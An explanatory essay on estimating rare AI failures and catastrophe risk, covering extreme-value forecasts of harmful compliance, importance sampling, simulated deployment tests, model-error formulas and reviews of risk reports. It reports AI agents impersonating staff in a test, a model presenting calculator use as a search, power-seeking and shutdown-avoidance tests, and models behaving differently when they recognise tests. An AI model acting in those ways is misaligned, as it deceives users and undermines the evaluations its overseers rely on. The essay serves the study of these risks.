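Good records can also help prevent harm. American anaesthetists and their insurers have long pooled malpractice claims to find out what goes wrong and improve safety standards. Deaths related to anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues say that experts widely credit this work as a major cause of the decline. Hospitals also know how many operations they perform, so they can tell whether the rate has fallen.

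Near misses are the most useful incident data for estimating catastrophe rates. In October 2026, for example, AI agents in a safety test run by the company Trajectory Labs tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. If there were 100 comparable near misses a year and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the risk would be about 1% a year. Better reporting could make the count of near misses fairly accurate, but estimating the chance that one becomes a catastrophe would require understanding how such events escalate and what usually stops them.

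## Forecasting a model's rarest failures from test results

Incident records cover only harm from AI systems that people already use. Before releasing a model, a developer can run it on a large set of test prompts and count the failures. This works well for common failures but not for the rarest ones, because a popular model receives far more prompts after release than anyone can test beforehand.

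*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of containing such a prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about 100. Even a million test prompts without a failure are weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, they put a 95% upper confidence limit of about three in a million on the failure rate, which still allows about 30,000 failures in ten billion prompts.

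### Extending a line through the riskiest prompts

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a request 9,999 times and comply the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. Their method has five steps:

1. Estimate the probability $p$ that each test prompt causes the failure, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one specific bad answer.
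2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, assume that about one prompt in 1,000 is as risky as the top one, two in 1,000 are as risky as the second, and so on.
4. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the number of prompts in use, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

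The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the highest score rises by the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues have reasons to expect this pattern, but they are still assuming it, and the line would bend under the other two.

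Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in a million chance. If the developer sampled one answer per prompt, she would probably see no failures. But a line through those two points gives the following forecast.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one causes a failure |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
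| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The forecast is sensitive to luck. If the riskiest test prompt had a chance of 1 in 30,000 instead, the last figure would be about 1 in 70. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance and measured how likely each request was to produce a specific harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000.

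The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were off by a factor of ten or less, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average gap between the forecast and the true probability was less than two percentage points.

A smaller experiment was closer to what a developer would want to know. Jones and colleagues sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used a rough check for useful instructions, rather than looking for one specific answer. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would succeed on more than half of attempts.

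Jones and colleagues compared the line, fitted to the top ten scores, with a bell curve fitted to all of them. In the main experiment, the bell curve underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. When they forecast how often prompts above a certain level of risk would occur, the line was off by a factor of six or seven on average and the bell curve by a factor of at least 2,000. Scores on ordinary prompts are evidently poor predictors of scores on the worst ones, even when all the prompts ask for the same thing.

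The method also worked on misaligned actions, such as a model choosing to gain power or avoid shutdown, but its advantage was smaller. These tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it would do.

None of the forecasts covered more than about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Going from 1,000 test prompts to ten billion in use would mean extrapolating by a factor of ten million. Jones and colleagues think the method could handle much larger deployments with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That is true of the distance on the plot, but a slight bend in the tail causes a larger error the further the line extends.

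### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum mathematically derived the sources of error in these forecasts. One source is luck in the ranking. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts as a one-in-1,000 prompt. That prompt has about a 10% chance of being one in 10,000 or rarer, but almost no chance of being as common as one in 100. With ten points on the line, this makes forecasts too high on average. The error has the same distribution for every model, apart from a scale factor. A different rule for assigning rarities can remove the average error, but the random variation remains.

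Forecasts can also be wrong because the tail curves. If the tail is lighter than exponential, the forecast is too high because the highest scores grow more slowly than the line, and if it is heavier, the forecast is too low.

The most worrying source of error is a kind of prompt that the test doesn't contain. Suppose the forecast in the table is right for ordinary prompts, but one prompt in 50,000 is of a different kind that causes a failure half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none of these, in which case the developer would forecast a highest risk of 1 in 60 among 100,000 prompts. But the 100,000 prompts have an 86% chance of containing at least one, which would make the highest risk 1 in 2.

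Real prompts seem to cause this sort of underestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of conversations and measured the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

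Jones and colleagues forecast too high more often than too low, but they used requests that a model had been instructed to write. Real users' prompts are more varied, so a small sample is more likely to miss a dangerous kind. A heavier tail could also explain the difference. Either way, developers should be cautious about applying the 72% figure to real users.

### Training a model to fail predictably

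If a test contains no trace of a dangerous kind of prompt, fitting a better curve to the results won't improve the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large set representing real use. They use the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

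The main experiments used two artificial settings. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. In the other, a program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Both settings included a rare, dangerous kind of case that was usually missing from the small set but present in the large one. On new cases, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 on the grid, so the errors shrank by factors of roughly eight and four.

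Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk, did much worse than the new training in the password game, with a factor below six. On the grid it did just as well, with a factor of 15. The new training did better there only after Schwarzer and Niekum added a statistical correction to both sets of forecasts, which raised the factor to 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training.

A model can become more predictable by failing more often. In a version of the password game without the usual safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main method avoids this by ignoring any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk. With that rule, training made the riskiest prompts far safer and more predictable.

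The gains on real toxic prompts were smaller. Schwarzer and Niekum's first attempts ruined the model's answers. A later version, which changes the model as little as possible, cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

This approach is promising for dangers that already appear in the training prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new examples of the kinds of prompt used in training, and only on models with at most 8 billion parameters. There is no evidence yet that it makes a model's response to a new kind of prompt more predictable.

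### Estimating rare failures directly

Developers can also make failures more common on purpose and then correct for having done so. This technique is called importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of an outcome $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability under the altered conditions, the estimate from $k$ samples is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a harmful answer normally has a 1 in a million chance, and the altered conditions raise this to 1 in 10. A thousand samples would contain about 100 failures. Each counts as only 1/100,000 of a failure, so the estimate comes out at one in a million. With ordinary sampling, the developer would need about a million samples to expect even one failure.

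Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to the answers that a model gives to a single prompt. They altered several open models to make harmful answers more likely. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Their results also show how misleading testing only one answer per request can be. They gave models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. The most likely answer from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was harmful for only 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

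Even a precise estimate for one prompt may not apply to a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make the new versions more effective. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording. To allow for this, they estimated the risk for thousands of reworded requests and used 30% of them to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, so this was a much easier test than the one Jones and colleagues used for their forecasts.

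Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with extrapolation for estimating how often a model would produce a particular token. They used three very small models and randomly generated prompts. They ran about four billion prompts to find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, but each method could use only 65,536 prompts.

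Importance sampling did best, followed by an extrapolation method that used the model's internal calculations. The other extrapolation method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, did barely better than guessing the same probability every time.

But importance sampling works only if someone can find examples of the failure. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), a search for prompts that trigger the rarest outputs often finds none, so the estimate is zero. Extrapolation from internal calculations tends to overestimate how likely these outputs are. For a severe failure, wrongly estimating zero is probably the worse mistake, since it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Schwarzer and Niekum add that causing many severe failures on purpose may itself be dangerous, which is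 a good reason to keep working on extrapolation.

Angell and colleagues' method also requires a copy of the model's parameters, which most companies don't share for their best models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only prompts and answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one answer in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, an answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the fourth. With as few as 200 answers, they estimated how often models, including the leading commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers.

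Eshra and colleagues used a random generator to produce their prompts, though, and the estimates changed substantially when they used a different one. They say the results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but should not be read as failure rates in actual use.

### When use differs from the tests

Every method here estimates how often a model fails on a particular set of prompts, so its result applies to real use only if the prompts there are similar. Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and their simulated real-world prompts from the same pool, which guaranteed that the two sets were similar, but a developer can't be sure that its test prompts resemble the ones users will send.

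A small change in the mix of prompts can greatly increase the number of rare failures. Suppose a model fails on one in 100 million of the prompts that people send today, or 100 times in ten billion prompts. Then a new use appears that makes up only 1% of prompts but causes a failure one time in 100,000. If the other prompts stay the same, the model would now fail about 1,100 times in ten billion prompts.

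*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI makes its tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next answer. It counts the failures and uses the result as a forecast. After release, it counts failures in real conversations the same way to check the forecast.

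Across three releases and 20 kinds of failure, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as the forecast worked about as well overall, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation was more useful for failures that became much more or less common. Its worst forecast was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulated software differed from the real software.

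Williams and colleagues also repeated the exercise with public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is surprisingly small given how much the use of AI had changed. This is encouraging for fairly common failures but much weaker evidence about the rarest ones, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million.

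Old conversations, like incident records, can't show what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked. People who want a model to fail will also look for prompts that work and share them, so prompts that were extremely rare in the tests could become common within days.

### Models that recognise tests

A forecast can fail even if the prompts are suitable, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Williams and colleagues checked how easy tests are to recognise by asking GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests and 5.4% of those from real conversations. The model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

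Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 situations that it takes to be real but only one in 100,000 that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, it will misbehave in about one test in 50,000 and one real situation in 1,050. The tests would understate the risk by a factor of almost 50, and running more of them wouldn't correct the error. Tests could also overstate the risk if a model treats an obvious test as a game and does things it would never do for a real user.

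There is little evidence about the size or direction of the effect in current models. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal state suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how treating situations as tests changed the model's behaviour. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, which could make the effect harder to measure.

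Replaying real conversations greatly reduces the problem. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the model showed signs of suspecting a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. The method can also work for AI agents that use software tools, if another model imitates the tools' responses. When the imitating model had enough information about the original task, a model trying to tell the imitations from real records did no better than chance.

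But replays mostly contain ordinary situations. To see how a model behaves in a rare, high-stakes situation, a developer usually has to invent one, and invented situations are the easiest for models to recognise as tests.

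## Adding the chance that the model itself is wrong

The forecasts in the earlier sections all depend on assumptions, such as that test prompts resemble real ones or that losses follow a power law. If an assumption is false, the calculated probability may be worthless. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for this:

$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

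Here $X$ is the event, $A$ means the argument behind the estimate is sound, and $\neg A$ means it isn't. A risk analysis gives only $P(X\mid A)$, the chance of the event if its argument is sound.

Their example is an analysis that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The total is then

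$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

This total is a thousand times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Even if the original figure had been zero, the total would still be about one in a million.

The Student-t correction that Weitzman used allows for badly estimated parameters. This formula also covers a wrong functional form, a missing cause or an arithmetic error.

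### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth. In 1954, American physicists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4–8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, although they understood the theory. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

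If $T$, $M$ and $C$ mean that the theory, model and calculation are good enough, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C)$$

With values of 95%, 80% and 98%, for example, the argument has a 26% chance of failing, mostly because the model may not be good enough. Whether a model is good enough depends on the question. A growth model that is wrong by half a percentage point may be useless for planning a budget but adequate for judging whether growth will exceed 10%.

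AI forecasts have all three weaknesses. Hulten's theorem assumes an efficient economy, the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues leave out robots, and the Chinchilla study contained a calculation error because its fitting program stopped too early. That error mattered mainly for extrapolations to much larger models. Similarly, Ord and colleagues mention that an error in a standard Java search program went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

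Their evidence on how often errors occur comes from several fields:

- Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers. A statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.
- Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.
- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, largely from rounding and copying.
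- Audits of spreadsheets in real use found error rates of around 88%.

These figures measure very different things, and none of them is a failure rate for forecasts. Most rounding errors don't change a conclusion, and many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. A model of how AI will change the economy is surely more likely to fail than a typical physics calculation, so 1 in 1,000 would be far too optimistic for it.

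### The collider cases

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York in 2000, physicists considered whether it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, based on the similar collisions that cosmic rays cause throughout space. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

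The argument did turn out to have a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored the anthropic shadow, since nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues rightly treat this as evidence that expert safety arguments can fail. The case also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, since the corrected limit was 2,000 times lower than the original. $P(X\mid\neg A)$ is the chance of disaster given everything else we know, and it can be very low even if the argument was bad.

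The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva was black holes. Ord and colleagues calculated what someone would have to believe to accept the risk. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, $P(X\mid\neg A)$, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument, would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

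The safety analysis they were discussing did contain some backup. It made three arguments:

1. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay almost at once.
2. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep their electric charge. The Earth would then already have trapped similar black holes made by cosmic rays, without being destroyed.
3. If they neither decayed nor stayed charged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

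A second argument helps most when it can't fail for the same reason as the first. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing and are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. If half of each argument's risk comes from a shared cause, that chance rises to about 5%. Growth models and incident records share such a cause, since AI far more capable than past systems could make both misleading.

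### A growth forecast with a chance of failure

The numbers in this example are invented. A growth model gives a 1% chance that growth will exceed 10% in some year of the next decade. An analyst thinks the model has a 20% chance of failing, and that if it fails there is a 10% chance of such growth. The total is

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$$

The table shows the total after halving or doubling one input at a time.

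| Input | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own estimate (1%) | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Chance that the model fails (20%) | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| Chance of such growth if it fails (10%) | 1.8% | 4.8% |

The last input matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Most ways for a growth model to fail, such as an unexpected recession or slow adoption of AI, wouldn't cause growth above 10%. Someone could reasonably choose anything from 1% to 30%, which would put the total between 1.0% and 6.8%.

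If $m$ is the model's estimate, $f$ the chance that it fails and $q$ the chance of the event if it does, the formula becomes

$$P(X) = m + f\,(q - m)$$

The correction is therefore small when $m$ is close to $q$. With the same $f$ and $q$, a model estimate of 8% becomes 8.4%, and 10% doesn't change. An estimate of 30% falls to 26%. An estimate of one in a million becomes 2%, which comes almost entirely from $f$ and $q$, so the analyst could have skipped the model and argued directly about those two values.

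Ten ordinary years would be only weak evidence that the model was sound. If growth never exceeded 10%, the chance that the model was wrong would fall only from 20% to 18.5%. If growth did exceed 10%, that chance would rise to 71%.

### Averaging over rival models

An analyst who has several models can be more specific about how the main one might fail. Model averaging gives each model $M_k$ a weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to 1:

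$$P(X) = \sum_k w_k\,P(X\mid M_k)$$

In the Bayesian version, the analyst starts with a prior probability for each model and multiplies it by the probability that model assigned to the observed data. She then rescales the results to add up to 1. Models that predicted the data well gain weight.

In an average of several models' estimates of an extreme outcome, the model with the heaviest tail dominates unless its weight is tiny. The exponential curve for storm damage gives a one in ten billion chance of damage above $10 million, and the power law gives one in 21,000. With equal weights, the average is one in 42,000. Even if the power law gets a weight of only 1%, the average is about one in two million, almost 5,000 times the exponential estimate.

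Data from ordinary storms change the weights slowly. If the next thousand storms all caused less than $3 million of damage, that fact alone would lower the weight of the power law from 50% to about 17%. The average probability of a $10 million storm would still be about one in 125,000.

This problem is worse for AI and growth because data can't yet distinguish between Jones and Tonetti's three outcomes for automation. The weights would therefore stay close to the ones the analyst started with.

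Averaging also can't include a model that nobody has written. The forecasts built from task-level cost savings all put AI's contribution to annual productivity growth below one percentage point, so their average must be below one point too. A sensible forecaster would therefore reserve some weight for the possibility that every model is wrong. That means using the formula from Ord and colleagues again, with the same difficult guess about what happens in that case.

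### Mixing in a heavy tail

Another method keeps the fitted distribution but replaces a small part of it with something much wilder. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes this for AI systems that have too short a record to fit. One of the examples is a warehouse that starts using an AI-driven robot to pick orders. The analyst first borrows a "lookalike" distribution, in this case from older robots without AI, and then adds a small probability $\varepsilon$ of an extreme failure:

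$$F(t) = (1-\varepsilon)\,F_{\text{lookalike}}(t) + \varepsilon\,F_{\text{heavy}}(t)$$

Experts choose $\varepsilon$ and the heaviness of the second distribution, and revise both as data arrive. Statisticians call this a contamination mixture.

Suppose delays on the older robots follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. For the heavy part, let the chance of a delay longer than $t$ hours be $(1+t/2)^{-2}$, and let $\varepsilon$ be 1%.

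| Delay longer than | Lookalike alone | With the heavy tail mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36.8% | 36.9% |
| 3 hours | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 10 hours | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 24 hours | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in 17,000 |

The mixture leaves ordinary forecasts almost unchanged, but the probabilities in its tail depend heavily on the assumed shape. With two other reasonable choices from the same family of distributions, the chance of a 24-hour delay would be 1 in 240,000 or 1 in 2,500.

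If the mixture were right, about 9,000 orders would have a 95% chance of including at least one delay of more than ten hours. A busy warehouse could soon check these assumptions against its own orders, but nobody can run that check for AI catastrophes.

The mixture chooses a distribution separately for each order, which is different from a chance that the whole model is wrong. Over 10,000 orders, the mixture gives a 45% chance of at least one 24-hour delay. If there is instead a 1% chance that every order follows the heavy distribution, there is a 99% chance of no such delays and a 1% chance of about 59. The expected number of delays is the same, but the second case is much more dangerous for a company that can survive one long delay but not fifty. Model failure is usually more like the second case, because a wrong model is wrong every time someone uses it.

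### Estimating failure rates from past surprises

The most natural way to estimate $P(\neg A)$ is to list similar forecasts that people made in advance and count how many missed by so much that the model must have been wrong. If two out of ten did, the estimate is 20%, but the 95% range runs from about 3% to 56%. In the growth example, that range alone puts the total anywhere from 1.2% to 6.0%.

Counting how often models fail also requires judgement. Von Foerster's population equation, for example, counts as a success or a failure depending on the period. Forecasts from the same decade may also all miss because of one event, such as a pandemic, and ten such misses would provide far less evidence than ten independent ones.

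Memorable failures can distort the list. People still discuss Castle Bravo because it went wrong, and a list of such cases would make failure look far too common. Listing only models still in use would have the opposite effect, because modellers often drop or re-fit a model that has missed badly.

Even a perfect count wouldn't determine $P(X\mid\neg A)$, which depends on how far forecasts miss and in which direction. If 20 growth forecasts had failed and growth had exceeded 10% in none of those cases, the 95% upper limit on $q$ would be 14%. That record would be compatible with both the analyst's 10% and a value as low as 0.1%.

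Ord and colleagues suggest testing a model on smaller, more common events of the same kind. A growth model that gives a probability for 10% growth usually also gives one for 4% growth, and a few years of data can show whether that second probability is reasonable. If it isn't, that is a good reason to raise $P(\neg A)$, though passing the test wouldn't prove much about the tail.

### Objections to the formula

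Ord and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to have accurate values for the inputs, but they argue that crude ones are enough to show that an estimate of one in a billion is far too confident. They add that even if there were a 90% chance that their own paper was wrong and that people should accept the one-in-a-billion estimate, the remaining 10% would raise it to about one in ten million.

That is a good answer when the correction is a factor of a thousand. It doesn't help much in choosing between 1.8% and 4.8%, because the result mostly reflects the analyst's guesses. It may be more useful then to work backwards from the total. Someone who accepts the 20% chance of failure has to believe that $q$ is below 3.5% to keep the total in the growth example below 1.5%. People can then argue about whether that is plausible.

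**Allowing for model error can raise or lower an estimate.** The formula raises an estimate close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher, and lowers one close to 100%. Suppose an extrapolated trend gives a 95% chance that AI will pass some test by 2028. If there is a 20% chance that the trend breaks, and a 50% chance of passing if it does, the total falls to 86%, and the chance of missing the date almost triples, from 5% to 14%. Forecasters who use the formula to warn about catastrophe should therefore also use it on confident predictions of very fast progress.

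One objection is that this reasoning could inflate any fear, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. They also accept that some tiny probabilities are trustworthy, since lotteries depend on them.

This reply mostly works, but it depends heavily on judging which mechanisms are plausible. One check is to add up the results. Someone who gave each of 10,000 separate doomsday stories a one-in-a-million chance per year would have a 1% annual chance of doomsday, and should ask whether that total is believable. Likewise, the probabilities an analyst gives to explosive growth, stagnation and collapse, assuming the model fails, can't add up to more than 100%. For AI, people have proposed specific mechanisms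 for both catastrophe and explosive growth, so the pencil reply isn't enough to dismiss either, but the formula can't show how likely those mechanisms are.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, was low. The argument is a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. It is based partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models. One limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make that experience a poor guide.

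Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

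In terms of the formula, they thought that $P(\neg A)$ was high but $P(X\mid\neg A)$ was low. The second probability can rise quickly as AI models become more capable. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety argument has a 50% chance of being unsound. If the models are too weak to do much damage, the chance of catastrophe given an unsound argument might be 0.1%, which adds 0.05 percentage points to the total risk. If more capable models raise that chance to 5%, the same argument adds 2.5 points. A developer who reuses the argument for each new model could miss this increase, because the argument looks no worse than before.

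The review was only partly independent. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. The reviewers could find gaps in the reasoning, but they had little new evidence about the models.

An earlier METR review did use separate evidence. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. It found problems with a staff survey Anthropic relied on, including a small sample and a missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no". It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before fully automating it. This oversight is a flaw in the model behind the argument, which is more serious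 than a calculation error like the miscounted answer.

If METR had had only the report, it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This evidence serves as a backup, like the second and third arguments about black holes, though a lack of public reports is much weaker evidence than the survival of stars.

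Anthropic's misalignment rating has since moved from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post adds that the rating for existing types of chemical and biological weapons also got worse, after Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter). As with the collider in New York, people had relied on a safety argument for months or years before anyone found the flaw.

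In November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But METR thought these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That disagreement may matter more than the agreement about risk for deciding when to prepare, because an early warning is useful only while the risk is still low.

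## Asking people for the probability of extreme outcomes

The formula for model failure includes the probability of the event if the model is wrong, and usually the only way to get that probability is to ask people. But their answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question, and extreme events are so rare that people seldom learn whether a forecast of 0.1% should have been 1%.

### Answers that change with the question

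The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that humanity will be extinct by 2100. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same group first saw ten examples of probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then answered by completing the phrase "1 in X". The medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than the original 2%.

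The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so either could explain the difference in answers. Some of the examples were very rare events, which may have lowered the answers. A percentage scale may raise them, because people rarely use it to give numbers below 1%. The effect is probably weaker among experts, but even a factor of 600 would reduce an estimate of 3% to 1 in 20,000.

Wording also affects experts' answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some estimated the year by which this would reach a given probability, and their answers put the 50% date 17 years away. Others estimated the probability that it would happen by a given year, and their answers put the 50% date 34 years away.

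With both formats combined, the date was 2047. When other researchers in the survey considered every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Question order may explain part of the gap, since the second group had just thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The forecasts are now out of date, but a 69-year gap between answers to nearly the same question is a good reason not to trust either answer too much.

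*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cites an older finding from psychology that people give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws their attention to it, and may ignore it otherwise. People can also contradict themselves. For example, someone might give extinction a 1% chance but give each of five separate causes a 0.5% chance, for a total of about 2.5%.

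### Scoring a forecast of 0.1%

Tournaments often use the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% does worse than one who says 1% by an average of only 0.000081 per question. The penalty is the same for saying 50.9% when the true chance is 50%. The Brier score therefore gives forecasters almost no reason to distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

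Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend a logarithmic score instead, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Saying 0.1% when the true probability is 1% lowers the expected score as much as saying 58% when the true probability is 50%. A forecaster who gives an event no chance gets a score of minus infinity if it happens.

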